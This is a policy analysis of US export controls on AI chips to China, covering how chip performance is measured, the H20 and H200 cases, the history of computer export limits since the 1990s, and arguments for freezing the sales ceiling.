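# Will the United States change its performance limits on AI chips and tighten controls on Chinese buying of high-performance computing hardware?

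## What a chip performance limit is and what it means to raise one

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. A firm needs a US government licence to ship a chip above a certain speed to a Chinese customer, and the government normally refuses licences for the fastest chips. Other rules cover high-performance computing (HPC), which means supercomputers and large clusters of chips that work as one machine. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire describes the aim as hindering China's ability to develop or run AI models at scale, which takes enormous numbers of chips working together.

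A chip performance limit sets how powerful a chip companies may sell. One forecast is that Washington will raise its limits on AI chips and tighten its controls on Chinese buying of high-performance computing hardware. Raising a limit can mean allowing sales of more powerful chips, but people also talk of raising export limits when they mean making them stricter, which would give the forecast the opposite meaning. Here, raising a limit always means loosening it. Tightening means lowering the limit, covering more buyers and uses, or keeping the limit the same while chips improve, since a growing share of the market then exceeds it.

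### How the control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export regulations. On its list of controlled goods, entry 3A090 covers AI chips and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the controls on both and also restricted exports for use in Chinese supercomputers. The licence threshold is the performance above which a chip needs a licence for export to a given country.

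*Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the result is legally a licence requirement combined with a policy of turning applications down. News reports often call it a ban. Officials may review an application under a presumption of denial, which means they refuse it unless they see a strong reason to approve it. They may instead review it case by case, which means they judge it on its merits with no initial leaning towards refusal.

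The policy that applies depends first on the destination. The rules are strictest for Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. CSIS counted 24 of them in late 2024, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Hong Kong counts as part of China for this purpose, and the chip rules treat Macau like the D:5 countries.

A Chinese company could easily get round a control based only on destination by buying through a subsidiary in Vietnam. Since November 2023 exporters have therefore needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the buying subsidiary is. After exporters asked whether this rule still applied, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did. BIS also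 keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence, and it restricts certain end uses regardless of the buyer. The newest end-use control, from November 2026, concerns data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to chips made outside the United States. Without it they would achieve little, because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Under the text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, a foreign-made chip is subject to US regulations if it meets two conditions. First, it must come from listed American technology or software, either directly or because the factory, or a major piece of its equipment, is a product of that technology. Second, it must be on the control list, under 3A090 or a related entry. Advanced chip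 factories rely heavily on American equipment, so in practice nearly all the chips that the controls target meet the first condition.

The rule's geographical scope has grown. In December 2024, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024), it applied to chips bound for certain groups of countries, and to chips bound elsewhere only if the buyer had its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. It now applies to chips bound for any country, and BIS kept that worldwide scope when it revised the rules in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chips covered by the rule are subject to US regulations, but whether a shipment needs a licence still depends on its destination, buyer and intended use.

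So Nvidia cannot avoid the limits by shipping directly from Taiwan, and a Chinese designer such as Huawei cannot lawfully order an advanced AI chip from TSMC. The rule for supercomputers is broader and covers any foreign-made item, listed or not, that is made with the specified American technology, if the seller knows it will help build, run or repair a supercomputer in China or Macau.

### The two formulas

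BIS measures a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the official definition:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. A multiply-accumulate step multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and the computation in AI models consists mostly of such steps. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. For most purposes, then, TPP is the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies. If a chip has several processing units, their TPPs are added together.

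Multiplying by bit length makes different kinds of arithmetic comparable. Chips usually work about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the product stays roughly constant. The bureau's example is a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits, both of which give a TPP of 4,800. If the results differ, the chip's TPP is the highest one.

Many chips can skip some multiplications by zero, a feature called sparsity, and manufacturers often advertise the resulting doubled speed on datasheets. TPP uses the lower figure, for "dense" calculations with nothing skipped.

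The second formula is for performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Only logic dies made with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area. Without this measure, a manufacturer could split a powerful design into small pieces, each under the TPP limit, and a buyer could wire many of them together.

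Entry 3A090 combines the two measures in a pair of paragraphs that BIS introduced in October 2023, through the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

- Paragraph .a covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.
- Paragraph .b covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

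Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming graphics cards, fall outside both paragraphs unless their TPP reaches 4,800. Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, is just above that figure, with a TPP of 4,992.

### Four chips against the limits

Nvidia made the H20 for China after the October 2023 rule. The chip's published speed is 296 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits, which gives a TPP of 296 × 8 = 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Its die is about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2.9, just under the 3.2 threshold. The H20 therefore falls outside 3A090 altogether, and Nvidia probably designed it to do so.

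Although the H20 fell outside the entry, the government told Nvidia by letter in April 2025 that it would need a licence for the chip, as the company disclosed that month. The published thresholds apply generally, but BIS can also impose further licence requirements on individual companies.

The H200 is the full-strength chip from the same generation as the H20. Nvidia's datasheet lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits with sparsity. The dense figure is half that, 1,979, which gives a TPP of 15,832. This is 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold and 6.7 times the H20's TPP, consistent with McGuire's statement that the H200 has over six times the H20's processing power. The B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, performs about 4,500 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits, for a TPP of 36,000. The table also includes the MI325X, a competitor to the H200 from the American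 company AMD. The table's last column uses the policy for China that BIS adopted in January 2026.

| Chip | Dense operations per second at 8 bits (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Within 3A090? | Treatment of a licence application for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 | No | Within the range for case-by-case review |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes | Case-by-case review |
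| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6,000 | Yes | Case-by-case review |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | about 8,000 | Yes | Presumption of denial |

### Why memory bandwidth matters

The H20 has a low TPP, but its memory, shown in the table, gave Chinese companies good reason to want it. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that can move between a chip's memory and its processor each second. When it is too low, the processor sits idle waiting for data. CSIS notes that no operator of a data centre costing billions of dollars can tolerate chips that sit idle most of the time. Leading AI chips therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed right beside the processor.

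Training a model takes both processing speed and memory bandwidth, but McGuire writes that bandwidth is often the more important of the two for running a finished model. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the processor has to read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each and all used for every token, requires reading 70 GB per token. As a rough estimate, an H200, which reads 4,800 GB per second, can therefore produce at most about 69 tokens per second for a single user, and an H20 about 57. The H20 has only 15 percent of the H200's processing power but 83 percent of its speed on this task. The H20 falls further behind when serving many users at once, because each pass through the parameters then serves all of them and processing speed matters more.

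Entry 3A090 uses a bandwidth measure only in paragraph .c, which covers HBM sold separately from a processor. Bandwidth became a test for finished AI chips in other ways, including through the January 2026 licensing policy. McGuire lists memory bandwidth and TPP as the two parameters that decide which chips the United States bans, which is a fair account of practice but less precise than the text of 3A090.

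### The licence threshold and the sales ceiling

That policy also shows why "the limit" can mean either the licence threshold or the sales ceiling, which is the performance above which the government normally refuses a licence for China. For the strongest chips, the two used to be the same in practice. An exporter needed a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and could expect to be refused.

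In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) raised the ceiling on sales to buyers in China and Macau without changing the threshold at which a chip needs a licence. Chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB per second moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. Measured in TPP, the sales ceiling rose more than fourfold, and the MI325X falls just under it. The rule amended the parts of the regulations on review policy and licence applications but not the control list, where 3A090 still starts at the same figures.

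If the United States raises the threshold, exporters no longer have to apply for a licence to sell the newly freed chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can no longer track those sales or attach conditions to them. Raising the ceiling changes how officials review applications, but every sale still needs a licence and officials can still refuse it. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year from this change in review policy, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

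The limit is also easy to change. BIS issued the January rule as a final rule that took effect on publication, and the statute behind the export regulations exempts such rules from the usual advance notice and public comment. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy noted in its memo *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* that no law then prevented BIS from revising the rule again to admit Blackwell chips or the next generation, Rubin. BIS could restore the presumption of denial just as quickly.

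### Three parts of the forecast

A single yes or no will not do for a forecast about "the limits", because three separate things can change.

The sales ceiling is the easiest to observe, because it is a number in a published rule and a chip's datasheet shows whether the chip exceeds it.

The rules on buyers determine which companies, countries and uses the controls cover, and they can tighten while the performance limit rises. In 2026, the United States raised the limit in January and tightened the rules on Chinese use of data centres abroad in November. Under the January rule, a Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Shanghai gets case-by-case review, but it still faces a presumption of denial if it wants them for a data centre in Singapore.

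Renting falls under this heading too. In a 2009 advisory opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the export regulations, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent chips abroad that it could not have bought.

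Enforcement can be stricter or looser than the written rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added a worldwide licence requirement for the most powerful chips. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but most of it remained in the regulations until BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026, so for a year and a half the written rules were considerably stricter than the practice. Enforcement is also limited by staffing, as BIS has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports. IAPS judges that once H200s are in China, BIS has almost no leverage over what happens to them. It cannot switch the chips off, and threatening to withhold future sales means little to a buyer who has already received several hundred thousand. Enforcement is the hardest part to forecast because it can change without any change in the published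 rules.

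## How US limits on exported computing power have moved since the 1990s

There is little public information about enforcement, but there is a long record of published limits, because the United States restricted exports of fast computers for decades before it restricted AI chips. Between 1994 and 2023 it changed the performance limit on computers for China fifteen times, each time allowing faster machines. By contrast, each new rule on AI chips from October 2022 to January 2025 covered more products, while the leading chips became several times faster. A base rate for the next change depends on how much weight one gives each record.

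### The supercomputer limit, 1992 to 2002

In the 1990s the US government rated computers by composite theoretical performance, an estimate of speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1992 exporters needed a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a Congressional Research Service report (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). The government worried that other countries would use fast computers for military purposes, such as designing weapons and breaking codes. A country that has already tested nuclear weapons can also use such computers to simulate further explosions from its test data.

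In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports, placing China in Tier 3 with Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Exporters could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in Tier 3 without a licence, but needed one to sell military buyers anything above 2,000 MTOPS. Exporters had to determine whether a buyer was civilian or military.

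That arrangement failed within about a year. *Export Controls* (1999), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reports that in 1997 several high-performance computers were exported without a licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb, and that a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems machine to a Chinese army weapons research institute in Changsha. The Sun machine came back to the United States, but the Russian ones only moved to a commercial computing centre in the same town, after two years of negotiation.

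Congress responded in November 1997 through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy bill, for fiscal year 1998. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, and had to apply for a licence if any of the reviewing departments objected within ten days. The president could still raise the limit, but first had to send Congress a report on whether foreign suppliers already sold such computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect US security. The new limit could take effect only six months after the report, a wait Congress later cut to 60 days.

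Despite the reporting duty, presidents announced five more increases in the limit between July 1999 and January 2002. President Clinton justified the first three, announced by August 2000, by citing the extraordinary speed of change in the computer industry. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so an ordinary office machine could exceed the civilian limit of 1996. If the government had kept that limit, it would have had to license exports of personal computers.

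Clusters further weakened the controls. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) describes clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS built from ordinary parts, when the licence threshold for a single computer was 28,000. GAO concluded that the whole control system was ineffective because buyers could combine uncontrolled computers to get computing power they could not buy in a single machine.

But GAO did not accept that this justified each increase. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told its auditors that a cluster is harder to run than to build. In *Export Controls* (2002), GAO objected that the increase to 190,000 MTOPS would let countries of concern buy computers they had struggled to build themselves. The claim that China could buy elsewhere was also weak when the increases began. In *Export Controls*, its testimony on its 1998 findings, GAO judged that Tier 3 countries could not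 freely get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers.

GAO found the presidents' justifications for raising the limit inadequate in 2000, 2001 (*Export Controls*), 2002 and 2006, but the increases went ahead. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 to keep the reporting requirements, which suggests that members wanted a say over the limit even though they had not used it to keep the limit down.

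### Adjusted peak performance, 2006 to 2023

In 2006 the government replaced the measure itself. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), MTOPS gave cheap machines too much credit. It counted arithmetic on short numbers, which ordinary processors had learned to do quickly for sound and video, and this overstated their scientific ability by as much as a factor of two. The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more and adds up the processors with a weight for each type:

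Adjusted peak performance = sum over processors of (weight × trillions of 64-bit operations per second)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. Vector processors apply one instruction to a long row of numbers and suited the most demanding military simulations. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). Under the first limit, 0.75 WT, exporting a vector machine required a licence above roughly 0.83 trillion operations per second, and exporting an ordinary cluster required one above 2.5 trillion.

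The change was also a large relaxation. The bureau argued that a lower limit would be pointless because Chinese clusters were already on the Top500 list of the world's fastest computers. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) finds that 28 of 29 computers that the Commerce Department had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002 could, after the change, go to China, India or Russia without a licence or conditions. The Defense Department replied that such systems last only three to six years, so many of those exports were becoming obsolete. GAO answered that a machine too old for the US government might still be of military use to another country, an argument that was made again two decades later about older AI chips.

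From then on the limit followed the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that set lists of sensitive goods by consensus. Its members raised the limit as processors improved. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) doubled it because manufacturers had begun selling processors with eight cores, which would push standard machines over the old limit without any change in design. The bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised it from 8.0 to 12.5 WT. The bureau's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) made the last increase, from 29 to 70 WT, because large servers for banks, hospitals and genetics laboratories were about to exceed the old limit. The members expected the new one to last a few years.

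| Date | New limit for exports to China | Reason given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | Starting level | McLoughlin and Fergusson |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | New technology and a wider range of uses | McLoughlin and Fergusson |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS civilian, 2,000 military | A Stanford study on the worldwide spread of the technology | McLoughlin and Fergusson |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS civilian, 6,500 military | Rapid change in the computer industry | GAO |
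| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS civilian | The same | GAO |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers | The same | GAO |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Clusters were making such power available abroad | GAO |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Availability of such computers | GAO |
| April 2006 | 0.75 WT (new formula) | Chinese clusters; a better measure | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 2011 | 1.5 WT | Wassenaar agreement of December 2009 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
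| July 2012 | 3.0 WT | Processors with six and eight cores | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| September 2016 | 12.5 WT, from 8.0 | Wassenaar agreement of December 2015 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Agreed December 2017 | 29 WT, from 16 | Keeping up with technology | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| March 2023 | 70 WT | New servers would exceed 29 WT | Bureau of Industry and Security |

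The WT limit also rose twice between the dated rows of the table, from 3.0 to 8.0 WT and from 12.5 to 16 WT. The MTOPS limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. The WT limit rose 93-fold in seventeen years, doubling about every two and a half years.

### The AI chip limits, 2022 to 2025

Adjusted peak performance was a poor way to spot AI chips because AI models run mostly on numbers shorter than 64 bits, and the government had stopped counting that arithmetic in 2006. Nvidia rates its A100, the 2020 chip that sits just above the AI limit, at no more than 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second. Applying the 0.3 weight gives 5.9 WT, a fifth of the supercomputer limit in force in 2022.

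In October 2022 BIS therefore introduced a separate control for chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) wrote a year later that China wanted advanced chips and supercomputers for AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. The first version covered a chip only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and its interconnect, the links over which it exchanges data with other chips, carried at least 600 GB per second. The interconnect requirement reflected how companies train large models, by dividing the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

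A chip escaped the control if it fell short on just one of the tests. About a month later Nvidia was offering the A800, an A100 with the same computing speed but with its links cut from 600 to 400 GB per second. In 2023 it did the same to the newer H100 and called the result the H800. Chinese companies lost some efficiency because of the slower links, but engineers can hide much of the delay by moving data while the processors work on other calculations. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

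BIS closed that route in October 2023 by dropping the interconnect test. A law firm's summary, *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023), describes the speed threshold as largely unchanged, with a performance density test added. Since the A800 and H800 computed as fast as the originals, both now needed a licence. In the Federal Register notice, BIS also clarified a vague clause that had covered any other listed item with the same performance by naming the nine entries it meant.

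Nvidia responded with the H20, which has the H100's link speed but a small fraction of its computing speed. The earlier H800 had kept the full computing speed but had slow links. The press reported on the H20 within a month of the rule. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 4090, had a TPP of about 5,300, above the limit of 4,800, so Nvidia sold a slower version, the RTX 4090D, in China.

In both rounds, Nvidia had a new product ready or in preparation within a few weeks, while the government took far longer to respond. The A800 was on sale for about eleven months before BIS acted. About seventeen months passed between the first reports of the H20 and the licence requirement of April 2025. A numerical limit makes this easier because chip designers know exactly how much performance to remove.

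In December 2024 BIS began to require licences for a component, HBM, with a bandwidth of more than 2 GB per second per square millimetre of the stack, a level that all HBM then in production exceeded. Chinese firms such as Huawei could design AI processors but depended on foreign memory for them. The requirement did not apply to memory already mounted beside a processor, so for the next four months a Chinese company needed a licence to import an HBM stack by itself but could still import H20s carrying 96 GB of HBM each.

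The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended the limits to most of the world. Companies could have shipped chips to 18 close allies with few restrictions. Most other countries would have received national allocations of about 790 million TPP each over three years, or roughly 50,000 H100s, with larger amounts available to data centre operators that met security conditions. The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from using third countries to buy or rent chips they could not import. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that the rule placed new global requirements on a fast-moving industry, and delayed the compliance date to let companies study it and comment. The bureau gave up enforcement two days before that date, so companies never had to comply.

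After that, the limits moved less consistently. In 2025 the government restricted the H20 and then allowed it again within a few months, and in January 2026 it raised the performance ceiling for sales above the level of the H200.

### Which record is the better guide

The government raised the old limits because desktop computers, mass-market processors and clusters of both were getting faster, not because the fastest computers were. The limits had always been far below the speed of the fastest machines. In 2005 the world's fastest computer, built by IBM, ran at 92 trillion operations per second, while the 2006 limit covered an ordinary cluster running at 2.5 trillion. Each time a standard commercial product was about to need a licence, the government raised the limit. In the rule that set it at 29 WT, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that, without another increase the following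 year, it would receive 600 more licence applications annually.

This pressure is much weaker for data-centre AI chips, because very few companies make them and they aren't used in ordinary office computers. The nearest equivalent was the RTX 4090, a mass-market product that exceeded the limit. In the 1990s that would probably have led to a higher limit, but in 2023 BIS left the limit unchanged and Nvidia made a slower card. Clusters are also less of a problem, since the control applies to the individual chips in them.

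The purpose of the limits has also changed. The Wassenaar limit was a common figure that dozens of governments had to accept, meant to leave ordinary trade alone. Washington set the AI limit by itself, to hold back China's capability. The newer approach has not simply replaced the older one, however. In March 2023, five months after the first AI chip controls, BIS more than doubled the supercomputer limit while leaving the chip limit in place.

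The AI licence threshold has gone four years without an increase, but gaps this long have happened before. The computer limit stayed the same for four years after 2002 and for about five after 2006. BIS's decision in October 2023 to extend the control to slower chips has no parallel in the older record.

The sales ceiling fits the older pattern better. If the 4,800 figure had grown from October 2022 at the pace of the WT limit, it would have reached about 11,500 by January 2026, or about 45,000 at the pace of the MTOPS limit. BIS chose a ceiling of 21,000, which lies between the two. The match may be a coincidence, because this is one observation and the decision had causes unrelated to ordinary hardware catching up. Still, an exporter in 2000 would not have found a fourfold rise after three years strange. Unlike the older increases, the one in 2026 did not remove the need for a licence.

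The AI-era record seems the better guide to the licence threshold over the next year or two, and the older record a reasonable guide to changes over a decade. The older pattern would become more relevant if China produced large numbers of chips near the limit, because the foreign supply that is now only predicted would then exist.

### How past predictions turned out

Several officials indicated where the limits were heading, and most of them proved wrong. McLoughlin and Fergusson record that in January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the computer controls and advised his successor to seek repeal of the 1998 act's requirements. Hardware limits were still in place a quarter of a century later, and the Commerce Department was still sending Congress the required report in January 2023.

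Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States would seek as large a lead as possible in key technologies, instead of aiming, as before, to stay only a couple of generations ahead. The chip limits matched that aim until January 2026, when a different president was in office.

Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said in October 2023 that the chip rules would probably change at least once a year. The next major update came nearly fourteen months later, roughly the pace she predicted. In December 2023 she warned chip designers that if they built a new product around the cut-off to enable AI, she would control it the next day. The H20 was such a product, and it was still not controlled when she left office in January 2025.

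The AI Diffusion Rule was also a forecast, since it set out allocations through 2027, and none of them took effect. Across these failed forecasts, officials were fairly reliable about what their own administration wanted and less reliable about how fast it would act, and they could not speak for the next administration. A forecast that reaches past January 2029, when the next presidential term begins, should therefore give little weight to current policy statements.

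A forecaster who extended the AI-era trend from January 2025 to December 2026 would have expected all the rules to tighten. That was right about Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad but wrong about the sales ceiling. One who extended the older trend would have expected a higher licence threshold, which did not happen, but would have been better prepared for more powerful chips reaching China. Neither would have expected the government to loosen one part of the system and tighten another in the same year.

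## The view that the limit should stay put while chips improve

Many critics in Washington of the January 2026 decision to raise the sales ceiling want BIS to freeze the ceiling, or lower it again, while American chips improve beyond it. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* takes the strictest position, that the United States should deny China all AI chips.

The view has support in both parties. In December 2025, days before President Trump announced the H200 sales, three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the *Secure and Feasible Exports of Chips Act of 2025*. For 30 months, the Commerce Department would have to refuse China anything above the limits then in force, and after that give Congress a month's notice of any change, Il Sole 24 Ore reported in *Safe Chips Act*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 in January for another bill, the AI Overwatch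 Act, according to Roll Call (2026). The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, had told a hearing that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell there freely, Nextgov reported in *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

### Why a frozen limit tightens by itself

McGuire writes that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation, and trails only in AI hardware. DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint.

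The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that with no American sales to China and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from the chips made in 2026. The range is wide because Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips run three times as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, and at the end of 2025 AI companies could use that extra speed for only some of their work.

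A fixed limit increasingly favours the leader as chips improve. Nvidia's A100 only just exceeds the licence threshold of 4,800 TPP. The GB300, a Blackwell chip, performs 15,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, for a TPP of 60,000, which is 12.5 times the threshold. The threshold has thus become much stricter without BIS changing it. The sales ceiling of 21,000 would also become stricter over time. It is well above the H200's TPP but only 35 percent of the GB300's.

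*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), makes the same point about totals. It concludes that the American lead will widen if American computing power keeps tripling each year while exports to China stay fixed. If the lead is tenfold today and China doubles its computing power every year, the lead grows to 15-fold after one year and 22.5-fold after two.

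A ceiling on each chip does not limit how many chips China buys, however. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the difference between selling a few hundred thousand H200-class chips and selling several million was what really mattered. The January rule does contain a quota:

Exports of a chip model to China ≤ 50% of that model's total US sales since launch

This quota should level off for the H200 because American customers have moved on to newer chips. IAPS expected it to grow by about 150,000 chips a quarter at first, then plateau. Keeping the performance limit where it is would therefore also keep the quota roughly fixed. If BIS raised the limit to admit Blackwell chips, the quota would jump too.

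### What a million H200s would add

Sales to China narrow the lead if they add to Chinese production rather than replace it. The Institute for Progress expects them to add to it because Chinese factories cannot meet domestic demand. It also expects Beijing to protect Huawei's market through procurement mandates and import restrictions, whatever sales Washington allows.

Sales could also narrow the lead by taking chips from American customers, but the evidence for this is weaker. The Institute for Progress itself found only weak public evidence that this happens when Nvidia sells existing H200 stock at current prices. Producing new H200s could reduce American supply more. CNAS points out that H200 and Blackwell chips compete for factory and packaging capacity at TSMC, and that one large memory maker had sold all its high-bandwidth memory through 2026.

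McGuire calculates that a million H200s, roughly the quota by his estimate, would raise the computing power installed in China in 2026 by 250 percent over domestic supply alone. The sum is:

Increase = computing power of the imported chips ÷ computing power of the Chinese chips made that year

If a million H200s equal 250 percent of Chinese output, that output must be about 400,000 H200-equivalents, each the computing power of one H200. CNAS came to almost the same output, 390,000, by averaging two outside estimates of Huawei's production. With the million H200s added, China would install 1.4 million H200-equivalents in the year instead of 400,000.

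To reach 250 percent, McGuire assumes that Chinese companies use the whole quota within the year and that Huawei makes no fewer chips as a result. The figure excludes smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also compares only the computing power added in one year, so China's total, including the chips already there, would grow by less than 250 percent.

The result depends most on Chinese output, and McGuire had used higher figures a month earlier in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. His median case there is that Huawei makes one million AI chips in 2026, and his deliberately high case is two million. Half the chips in each case would be Ascend 950s, which are slower than Huawei's 910C, so counting them all as 910Cs gives an upper bound on output. The 910C has about 80 percent of the H200's TPP. The table gives the result for each estimate.

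| Estimate of yearly Chinese output | H200-equivalents | Increase from one million H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, low (cited by IAPS) | 227,400 | 440% |
| CNAS | 390,000 | 256% |
| McGuire, implied by his January 2026 sum | 400,000 | 250% |
| Institute for Progress, high (cited by IAPS) | 606,400 | 165% |
| McGuire, December 2025 median | at most 800,000 | at least 125% |
| McGuire, December 2025 high | at most 1,600,000 | at least 62% |

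With McGuire's higher estimates, the effect could be a half or a quarter of the figure he published in January. But even in the last row of the table, the imports would equal more than seven months of Chinese production.

McGuire then applied the same quota to Blackwell chips. If American customers had bought five million GB300s, Chinese customers could buy 2.5 million, which he calculates would raise the computing power installed in China in 2027 by over 1,000 percent. By TPP, 2.5 million GB300s equal about 9.5 million H200s, so the increase exceeds 1,000 percent only if Chinese output in 2027 is below about 950,000 H200-equivalents. His median estimate in December was that China would make two million Huawei chips that year. If each matched a 910C, which is again a generous assumption, output would be 1.6 million H200-equivalents and the increase would be about 590 percent. With his high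 estimate of four million chips, the increase would be about 300 percent.

TPP also overstates the GB300's advantage, because the formula uses its 4-bit speed. At 8 bits, a GB300 does the work of about 2.5 H200s, and the two increases fall to roughly 400 and 200 percent. The exact figure of 1,000 percent therefore depends heavily on the assumptions used. But the warning still holds, because the quota for Blackwell chips could double or triple the year's supply even if Huawei did far better than most analysts expected.

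BIS has since approved nearly as many chips as the estimated H200 quota. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that it licensed that number for Chinese buyers, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to send. If all of them were H200s and all arrived, they would add 220 percent to an output of 400,000. The licences date from December 2025 to May 2026, but the records mark the chips "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). CSIS reports that Nvidia expected no meaningful H200 shipments in the near term because both governments were restricting them. McGuire's calculation is of what the rule permits, and actual deliveries may have been far smaller.

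### Chips built to run models

A limit on speed alone misses chips like the H20, whose fast memory makes them well suited to inference (running finished models). The Institute for Progress made this argument in 2025, when three Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion. It calculated that the H20 was 20 percent faster at inference than the H100, which has slower memory, at about 3,350 GB per second, and which the United States had already banned.

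When BIS wrote the first AI chip limits, inference mattered mainly after a company had finished developing a model. Developers now also use inference to build models. Existing models write training data for new ones. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Newer models also reason at length before they answer, so more computing power at that stage improves their answers.

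The institute proposed two ways to close the gap. BIS could control any data-centre chip packaged with HBM of a type that already needs a licence when sold separately, or it could add memory bandwidth to the control list as a third measure alongside TPP and performance density.

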